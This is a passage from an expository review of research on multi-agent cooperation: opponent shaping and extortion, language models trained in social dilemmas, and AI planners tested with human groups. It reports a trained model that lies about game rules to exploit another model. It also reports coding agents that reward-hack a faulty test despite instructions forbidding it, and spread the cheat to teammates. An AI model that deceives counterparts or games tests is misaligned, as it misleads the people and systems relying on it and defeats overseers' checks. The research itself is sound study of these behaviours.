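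People also sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than they would have had from mutual cooperation. These results come from long games in which the people knew they were playing against a computer.

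M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion when Lu and colleagues trained it against a co-player that always switched to its best response. It scored −0.71, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation. Against an ordinary naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner's updates were too small for it to adapt in time, and it averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS averaged −0.51. A co-player can always avoid such a loss against a fixed extortioner by defecting, but a slow learner may not be able to avoid it against a shaper that keeps changing its policy.

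### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Extortion works badly against other extortioners. If two players both use χ = 3, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) points out that this makes extortion unstable in large populations. A player that cooperates more than the extortioners around it earns more than they earn from each other.

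Extortioners can therefore help a population of defectors to start cooperating. An extortioner among defectors earns the same payoff as they do, so extortion can spread by chance. Once it has spread, players can earn more by cooperating than by defecting, which is never true among players who always defect. When Hilbe and colleagues removed strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever became cooperative.

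Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, found a similar process among learning agents. They trained shapers against naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the shapers learned extortion even when they began by always defecting. The researchers then paired the shapers with each other and let them keep learning. Each faced a co-player that rewarded it for cooperating more, and both became cooperative.

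Shapers that trained only with other shapers never stopped defecting against each other, because they had no chance to see that their behaviour could change what a co-player learns. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved the shapers from defection towards extortion, while playing against other shapers moved them from extortion towards cooperation. The shapers ended up cooperating stably with each other, though they still extorted the naive learners.

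This explains why Lu and colleagues' training schedule worked. They first paired M-FOS only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with copies of M-FOS. The copies ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained against them, but learns to reciprocate when trained against itself.

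It also explains why LOLA agents cooperate with each other. A LOLA agent calculates how to shape an imaginary naive learner that starts with the other LOLA agent's current policy. After one or two imagined updates, this learner still plays much like the other LOLA agent, so the calculation accounts for both shaping a learner and playing against another shaper. After many updates, the learner plays quite differently. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but tried to extort each other and received little reward when they looked many steps ahead. Adding a term for playing against the other agent's actual policy improved the results.

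The account also held when agents learned from sampled games, but only with an accurate training method. A naive learner usually updates on a large batch of games, so one move by the shaper has only a tiny effect on the update. The researchers' method, COALA-PG, adds up these effects across the batch. With the M-FOS update rule, which gives too much weight to the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

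They also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, where players could temporarily freeze each other. Shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the shapers less often. The learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because cleaner water produced more apples. When two shapers from a mixed training group met, they divided the cleaning more evenly.

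### Cooperation without separate shapers and learners

In these experiments, naive learners update between games and shapers take account of many such updates. Weis and colleagues asked whether one kind of agent could act as both learner and shaper. Their agents have memory and can adapt to a co-player during a game, as a naive learner does between games. Ordinary training changes the agents' parameters more slowly and can teach them to steer each other's adaptation.

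The agents trained on games of 100 rounds. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard algorithm, A2C, and a new one that uses a model of the game to predict the results of each action.

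Either of two changes made cooperation collapse into mutual defection. In the first, the researchers told the agents at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which strategy it was. The agents then didn't need to work out how a co-player was playing, so they had less reason to learn to adapt during the game. In the second, the researchers removed the fixed strategies. For the new algorithm, they also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so this comparison isolates the effect of the varied co-players somewhat less cleanly.

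To test their explanation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it faced and to approach the best response to it within the game.

Next, they froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to extort it. With the new algorithm, the new agent scored about 0.9 points per round, a little less than the 1 point that mutual cooperation gave in this version of the game. With A2C, it scored about 1.25.

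They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, each extortioner got the other to cooperate more, and training over many games reinforced this change. Pairs trained with the new algorithm ended up cooperating. Pairs trained with A2C also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection.

Training with a mixture of learners and fixed strategies combines all these steps. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, so other learners can extort them, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. The method is simpler than M-FOS or COALA-PG, but the designer has to do more in one respect. Both learners in the experiment were trained on the mixture, so it does not show what one such agent could achieve with a co-player trained elsewhere.

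### Larger groups and unfamiliar learners

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games, many of them with only two actions. The main exception is a seven-player version of Harvest from Melting Pot, where Duque and colleagues tested five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent with two unfamiliar, exploitative agents. The copies averaged 1.63 on the normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the best alternatives. But this score comes from the best of ten training runs, and it measures only the copies' own return, not whether the other two agents behaved any better.

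Shaping particular individuals in a group is harder. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for any number of players. Its extra term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages. The past advantages measure how well the game has gone for the agent, but not who was responsible. If one of six co-players has ruined the harvest, the extra term favours actions that hurt all six.

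Shapers may also meet learners unlike those they trained with. Khan and colleagues trained each shaper only against naive learners, then paired shapers with each other in a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of SHAPER earned about 16 points each, as did two copies of M-FOS, while two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing. When SHAPER played M-FOS, SHAPER earned 7.3 points and M-FOS earned 5.1.

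An agent can instead try to influence what its co-players believe about each other. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports some improvement in controlled mixed-motive games. In richer games with hidden roles, its results depended heavily on the quality of the agent's value estimates and the scale of its gradients.

### When only one side can shape

A naive learner may gain or lose from meeting a shaper. Khan and colleagues tested three shapers against naive learners in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the grid version. Each cell below lists the shaper's average first and the naive learner's second.

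| Shaper | Ordinary game | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |
| The Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |

In the ordinary game, all three shapers raised the pair's total, but the better a shaper did for itself, the worse its co-player did. A naive learner ended up worse off playing against M-FOS or SHAPER than playing against another naive learner.

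In the grid game, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold sets their chance of cooperating when they meet. Naive learners did about four times as well when paired with any of the shapers as when paired with each other. SHAPER picked up most of the defect coins early in its co-player's training. This left the co-player with cooperate coins, so it earned its first rewards by cooperating and learned to collect more cooperate coins.

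The result may be milder because a meeting counts only once both players hold a coin, so the shaper gains from a co-player that learns quickly and keeps taking part. This depends on the rules of the game. A designer who wants the co-player to benefit in other games too would have to include the co-player's gains in the shaper's reward, and might still be accused of manipulation.

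## Language models as influencing agents

Most of the agents described so far started with random behaviour and learned everything from a game's rewards. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing and its developer's training, and these often include cooperating. But when researchers trained models for their own reward in social dilemmas, the cooperative habits disappeared. Language models can also try to influence others by arguing, making promises and lying. In all the experiments below, the co-players are other models rather than people.

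### Ordinary training makes models greedy

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself, and each copy learned only from its own points. The training method, a version of GRPO, repeats the same deal of a game several times and reinforces play that scored above the average for that deal.

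The first game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and both know what each item is worth to each of them. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds secrets and conversation. Each round has four steps:

1. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1 point.
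2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both players request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to what they asked for.
4. Both players see the hands and the requests before the next round.

If the winner requests all ten coins and the loser requests none, the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 0, so each player averages 50 over many rounds. If both request everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, and each averages 27.5. A loser who requests everything therefore gains 5 points and reduces the winner's score by 50. Both players would do better over many rounds by requesting nothing when they lose, but in any single round a player scores more by requesting everything.

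Training drove every model family to greedy play in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing into greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands but still requested all the coins.

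### A model that reciprocates

The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which favours helping the co-player after the game has gone well for the agent and hurting the co-player after it has gone badly. The agent played about half of its practice games against older versions of itself. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named player's score first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
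|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator and selfish agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and selfish agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to selfish agents, which heavily exploited the unconditional cooperators. But the Advantage Alignment agents also exploited these cooperators to some extent. Unconditional cooperators never retaliate, which gives a reciprocating agent little reason not to exploit them. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earned 37.1 points with an Advantage Alignment agent, compared with 49.9 with another cooperator.

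The averages also obscure the complete failure of two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six would have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, so the method seems to work either very well or not at all. In the failed runs, the models' language eventually drifted, and the models often stopped following the required answer format.

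When the researchers repeated the Trust-and-Split training with another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers had reused the settings chosen for Qwen, so different settings might have worked, but so far the positive results come from a single model family.

Some simpler approaches failed too. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even with older versions as practice partners. With the term but without the older versions, they became greedy in Split No-Comm. Giving the term too much weight also backfired. The term multiplies the agent's past results by the co-player's current ones, and the product is positive when both are negative, so an agent could increase the term by doing badly itself. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced roughly the right behaviour in the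 Prisoner's Dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games.

To test how these agents affect another model's learning, the researchers froze them and trained a fresh Qwen model against them in Trust-and-Split. The new model could not exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is good evidence of influence, because the new model was rewarded only for its own points and had no built-in reason to reciprocate.

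By contrast, a newcomer trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to exploit its partner. It began to do so after about 50 training steps, even though GPT-OSS-120B has about 17 times as many parameters. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and requested fewer coins. In one recorded game, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider whether the newcomer might be deceiving it.

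A newcomer also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, in a single run. Both models date from 2025 and used low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold for current models or for the same models at higher reasoning effort. But it shows that a smaller model can learn to exploit a larger one by training against it.

### Shaping another model as it learns

The Advantage Alignment agents in that test had stopped learning by the time they met the newcomer. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, both players were learning. Each was a copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and answered with a single word or letter.

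The co-player updated after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five games, using its total points from all of them. The shaper's prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. Because this count carried over from game to game, the shaper could detect changes in the co-player's behaviour. An ordinary learner whose counts covered only the current game did not become a shaper.

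In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated often at first, but the shaper ended up with 3.96 points a round and its co-player with 0.10. The shaper sharply cut its own cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally cut most of the rest. Starting out cooperative did not protect the co-player, since those that initially cooperated about 75% of the time ended up with 0.01 points a round, compared with 0.07 for those that started at about 25%.

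The same method helped both players in a Stag Hunt. Players scored 4 points each if both hunted stag and 1 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter scored 3 and the stag hunter scored nothing. Without a shaper, nine out of ten pairs settled on hare, and the average score was 1.30 points. With a shaper, every pair settled on stag, and both players averaged 3.96. The shaper was still maximising only its own points, but its best outcome was also its co-player's.

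In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated only when the researchers raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which may seem more natural. The table gives the shaper's reward under each scheme.

| Shaper | Co-player | Game's own payoff | Mutual cooperation raised | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
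| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the raised reward, the shaper does best when both cooperate, but it still earns more by defecting against a defector (1 point instead of 0). It therefore has a reason to respond to defection by defecting, which lowers the co-player's payoff from defection. With the sum, the shaper gains 2 points by cooperating whatever the co-player does, so it always cooperates and a selfish co-player does best by defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the sum moved the equilibrium to this outcome, where the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

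In principle, a far-sighted shaper could still do well with the sum. It would lose 2 points in each round it punished defection, and gain 2 in each later round of mutual cooperation. But forgiving defection always gives a higher immediate reward than punishing it, which makes punishment hard to learn.

With the raised reward, the shaper averaged 5.88 including the bonus, but about 3 in the game's own points, close to its co-player's 2.86. These results come from one very small model choosing between two moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that shaping might work quite differently if the models could negotiate.

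### Changing the rules instead of the models

A designer can also change the rules under which models interact, without changing the models themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

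With repetition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round. With reputation, they changed partners every round but saw a record of the new partner's recent moves. The other two mechanisms need somebody to enforce them:

- A mediator moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.
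- A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their moves. With the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector keeps 2 instead of the 3 it would have had by cooperating, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of the 1 it would have had by defecting. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

The next table gives the models' average payoffs, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

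| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when there was no mechanism to support cooperation. When a mediator, a contract or repetition was added, selection favoured models that could work out how to benefit from cooperating. This is encouraging for a designer who expects users to switch to whichever model earns them most.

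Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though the simpler form of reputation does so only under a weaker notion of equilibrium. Universal defection is also stable, and the models differed in how well they avoided it. They did worst with reputation, where they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

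The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each model made a proposal, all the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect. One good proposal often got everybody to cooperate. A model could therefore influence a group by drafting a contract that its co-players accept out of self-interest, without steering how they learn. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Weaker models had more trouble with mediators, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

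The low score without a mechanism is partly due to the instruction to maximise points. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave older models no goal in a public goods game where players could pay to reward or punish one another. Some cooperated very well. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment that inspired the game, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. This suggested that training models to reason makes them more selfish, but in CoopEval the newer models defected with or without reasoning. CoopEval's mechanisms also had perfect enforcement and clearly stated payoffs, which models dealing with each other in the real world may not have.

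### Leading by example

A model may still follow a good example when nobody can enforce a contract. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed "anchoring agents" in groups of ten that played a public goods game for ten rounds. These agents were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The game tripled the contributions and shared them equally, so a player got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed.

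Without anchors, the models typically contributed about 55% of their wealth at first and less as the game went on. In the baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped this decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions, so they measure a change in how the other models behaved. Letting players see each individual's contribution helped about as much as adding one anchor.

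Selfish reinforcement learners, in contrast, exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally. The anchors contributed regardless of what anybody else did, so they gave the models no selfish reason to contribute. The models were not learning from rewards here, and most likely imitated the behaviour described in their prompts. However, they didn't follow the anchors fully. With two anchors in the group, the models contributed less relative to what they expected from the other players.

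To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers put each model in a single round with nine strangers and no anchors, leaving it only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Overall, models that had played with anchors contributed no more than those that had not. The choice of model made much more difference, as Gemini still contributed generously while GPT-4.1 contributed very little. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 contributed more if its earlier group had included two anchors and all contributions had been public.

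### Persuading a team

An agent's example may influence others more when the agent also argues for it. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "seed" agent to persuade its teammates to cooperate. They trained it by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A larger model, Kimi-K2, played thousands of games, and they trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce the examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated and gave principled reasons.

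In their game, two teams of five play a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. The members of each team speak in turn and then decide by majority vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for three, five and ten times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting.

Teams of ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, compared with 62.2% for teams of one seed and four ordinary agents. The seed's own vote counts towards the majority, so the rise is not all due to influence. When the seed could state its recommendation but not argue for it, cooperation fell to 38%, which suggests that most of the rise came from its arguments.

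The test may overstate their effect, though, because silencing the seeds seems to have also changed how they voted. Teams with three or four silenced seeds cooperated only 50% of the time, even though the seeds had enough votes to decide every round.

Training on general reasoning problems did not have the same effect. Even teams made up entirely of agents trained that way cooperated only 31% of the time. One Qwen seed also raised cooperation among Llama-3.1-8B agents from 65% to 92%, but had a smaller and less reliable effect on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In teams of ten, one seed was enough for at least 98% cooperation, perhaps because each speech reached more listeners, who could then repeat the argument.

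Influence spread much less easily when agents met in pairs. In a simulation where 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice to survive, trained agents traded well with neutral ones. But trades between neutral agents didn't improve even when 40% of the population was trained. They clearly improved at 50%, but mainly late in the simulation.

Some of the seeds' effect lasted after the researchers replaced them with ordinary agents. Teams that had played with three seeds cooperated 100% of the time before the replacement and 82.5% afterwards. The anchors' effect mostly disappeared, but that test used a new game with strangers. The seeds' teammates continued the same game, and their prompts still contained results the seeds had helped produce. Cooperation also lasted better in stories about pandemics or AI safety than in a version with only abstract payoffs, perhaps because the stories gave the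 remaining agents reasons for cooperating that they could repeat.

Persuasion was just as effective at reducing cooperation. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed to argue for defection, cooperation among Llama agents fell from 62% to 13%.

### How cheating spreads

Models can also pick up bad behaviour when nobody has trained an agent to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer, so honest code always failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer in that one case. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

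Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of them cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat labelled as accepted. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat, even without an example to copy.

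Some agents copied the cheat even after it was rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission. The submission also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

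Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no agent's work was labelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. As with the anchors, the effect seems to depend largely on what remains in the agent's prompt.

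Susceptibility also varied between models. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other models or other kinds of misconduct.

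Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates, but the timing and place of the warning mattered. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. A note that an honest agent left in the file of submissions made almost no difference. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An agent trained to keep such a team honest would therefore need to recognise a cheat and warn its teammates before the automatic check approved it.

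## Training a planner for human groups

The planners described earlier set payments, taxes and shares for artificial learners, which can play millions of games. People cannot play that many, so researchers at Google DeepMind have trained planners on virtual players, which are models fitted to records of human play. Real people take part only to supply the records and to test the finished planner.

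### The procedure and its weak points

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Record people playing the game under a range of simple rules.
2. Fit virtual players that predict what a person would do in the same situation.
3. Train the planner in games with the virtual players.
4. Freeze the planner and compare it with simple rules in games with new people.
5. Study the planner's decisions and write a simple rule that reproduces them.
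6. Test the simple rule on new people as well.

The records show only how people behaved under the rules that the researchers tried. A planner that finds better rules will lead its players into situations that nobody recorded, where the virtual players may be poor predictors of how people behave. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call this a general paradox, because researchers need good models of people to train a planner but need the planner to collect the right records for those models. People may also try to sway a planner if they know that their play will help to train it.

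In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly the virtual players' predictions go out of date. They repeated the first three steps seven times, starting with a random planner and recording new people under the latest version each time. On the fourth set of records, virtual players fitted to the first three sets had a prediction error about 14% higher than those also fitted to the fourth. The gap was about 23% for those fitted to only the first two sets. Repeating the steps brings the virtual players up to date, but it also exposes people to unfinished planners, which is acceptable only where a bad planner can do little harm.

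Training can make the mismatch worse. The planner's reward comes from the virtual players, so it will exploit a mistake in the model as readily as a real human tendency. Balaguer and colleagues limited how far the virtual players had to extrapolate by training the planner for 2,000 updates instead of 10,000 in every cycle but the last. Models that imitate individuals can also miss sudden changes in a whole group. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread much faster once enough people had one.

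The test on new people can make the planner look better than it is if the competing rules are weak. At the fifth step, the researchers may misread the planner and leave whatever made it work out of the simple rule. Testing the simple rule on people checks for this mistake, because a rule that does as well as the planner must contain the parts that matter.

### Rewiring a network

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner to advise people on whom to link with in a network. Groups of 16 played for 15 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. Cooperating cost the player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. The planner took the network and everyone's latest choice as input, then recommended making or breaking particular links.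 Players could refuse these recommendations.

The virtual players in this study were simple. Each had its own willingness to cooperate, θ, drawn at random. After the first round, it cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ · neighbours + β₂ · cooperating neighbours + β₃ · share of neighbours cooperating + θ)).

McKee and colleagues chose the β values to match human play in the three comparison conditions below. They also estimated how often people accept advice to make a link and advice to break one, depending on whether the other person has just cooperated. They then trained 30 copies of the planner, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds, on a reward that combined the players' earnings with the quality of the recommendations. The copies learned similar policies, and the researchers tested one copy on people.

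| Condition | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random advice on 30% of possible links | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering: separate defectors from cooperators, then link cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Across the four conditions, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. Cooperation then declined in every condition except the one with the trained planner, where it rose. The planner is not a player, so these rates describe only people's behaviour.

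The established approach was clustering, which protects cooperators and leaves defectors linked mostly to other defectors, making defection less profitable. The trained planner also linked cooperators with each other, recommending a link 99% of the time when two cooperators lacked one. But it broke up groups of defectors, always recommending that two linked defectors separate. In the early rounds, it often recommended linking a defector with cooperators. Later, it protected cooperators more by recommending that more of these mixed links be broken.

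The result was a dense core of well-connected players, 96.7% of them cooperators, surrounded by a sparse periphery where 61.2% were defectors. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, and nearly all of those neighbours cooperated.

### Why defectors changed their behaviour

A selfish player has little reason to start cooperating in that position. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 per round and would earn 0.20 by cooperating with them. A cooperator with ten neighbours, of whom seven cooperate, earns 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Under the trained planner, the average defector never earned less than the average cooperator.

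In the example, a defector who switched to cooperating in the hope of getting more links would need more than eight cooperating neighbours to beat the 0.40 from defecting, and the average earnings give little sign that switching paid off. McKee and colleagues think that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform to cooperating neighbours probably explain part of the effect.

The planner could discover this tendency only because the virtual players had it. Their formula uses only the number and behaviour of their neighbours, not payoffs. A planner trained on naive learners would probably not have surrounded defectors with cooperators, because naive learners would have kept defecting.

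McKee and colleagues then tested three hand-written planners on new groups:

- An "encouragement" planner followed the trained planner's apparent strategy, using only the two players' latest choices and the round number. It recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. Cooperation rose about as much as with the trained planner.
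- A "neutral" planner produced about as many links as the trained planner but ignored who had cooperated. Cooperation fell.
- A third planner made the network as dense as it could. Cooperation fell steeply.

These tests rule out the number of links as the explanation. They also show that the trained planner's success did not depend on anything hidden in its neural network. But they do not isolate the effect of encouragement, because the encouragement planner also gave cooperators more links and reduced defectors' links. A planner that placed defectors among cooperators without reducing their links would help separate the two effects.

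### Sharing out a common pool

A planner can also decide what each person receives. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool that starts full, with 200 units. In each round, the planner offers some of the pool to each of four players. Each player returns as much of the offer as they like and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. If the pool runs out, it never recovers.

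The pool stays the same size if the players return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. A player who keeps more than 29% gains at the others' expense, and if everyone does so, the pool shrinks.

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules that mix equal shares and shares in proportion to what each player returned:

offer to player i = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σc

Here R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is the amount player i returned in the last round, Σc is the total all four players returned, and w sets the mixture. Suppose the players returned 50, 30, 20 and 0 units. The total of 100 grows to 140, and the three rules divide it as follows.

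| Returned last round | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 52.5 | 70 |
| 30 | 35 | 38.5 | 42 |
| 20 | 35 | 31.5 | 28 |
| 0 | 35 | 17.5 | 0 |

With equal shares, the player who returned nothing receives as much in the next round as the one who returned 50. If shares are proportional instead, the player who returned nothing receives nothing, so they have nothing to return in later rounds and never receive another share.

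The researchers built the virtual players from records of 537 games. Each was a neural network with a memory of the game so far. It took the pool, the current offers and everyone's last returns as input and predicted what fraction of an offer a person would return. The planner's reward was the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds. It trained on roughly 77 million simulated games before the researchers froze it and tested it on people, with 40 groups for each rule.

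| Rule | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% of those that lasted |

Players kept about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the simple rules on this measure. The equal and mixed rules had low Gini coefficients because the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little. The proportional rule kept many pools from collapsing, but only by excluding players, often until one person had the pool to themselves.

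The planner also shut out players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, after which it made a generous offer that brought the player back in. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a direct test of this in which the researchers gave the planner false information about the pool during simulated games. The planner acted much like the proportional rule when they understated the pool by 90%, and shared more equally when they overstated it.

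### A simple rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues turned this observation into a rule. They kept the formula above but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

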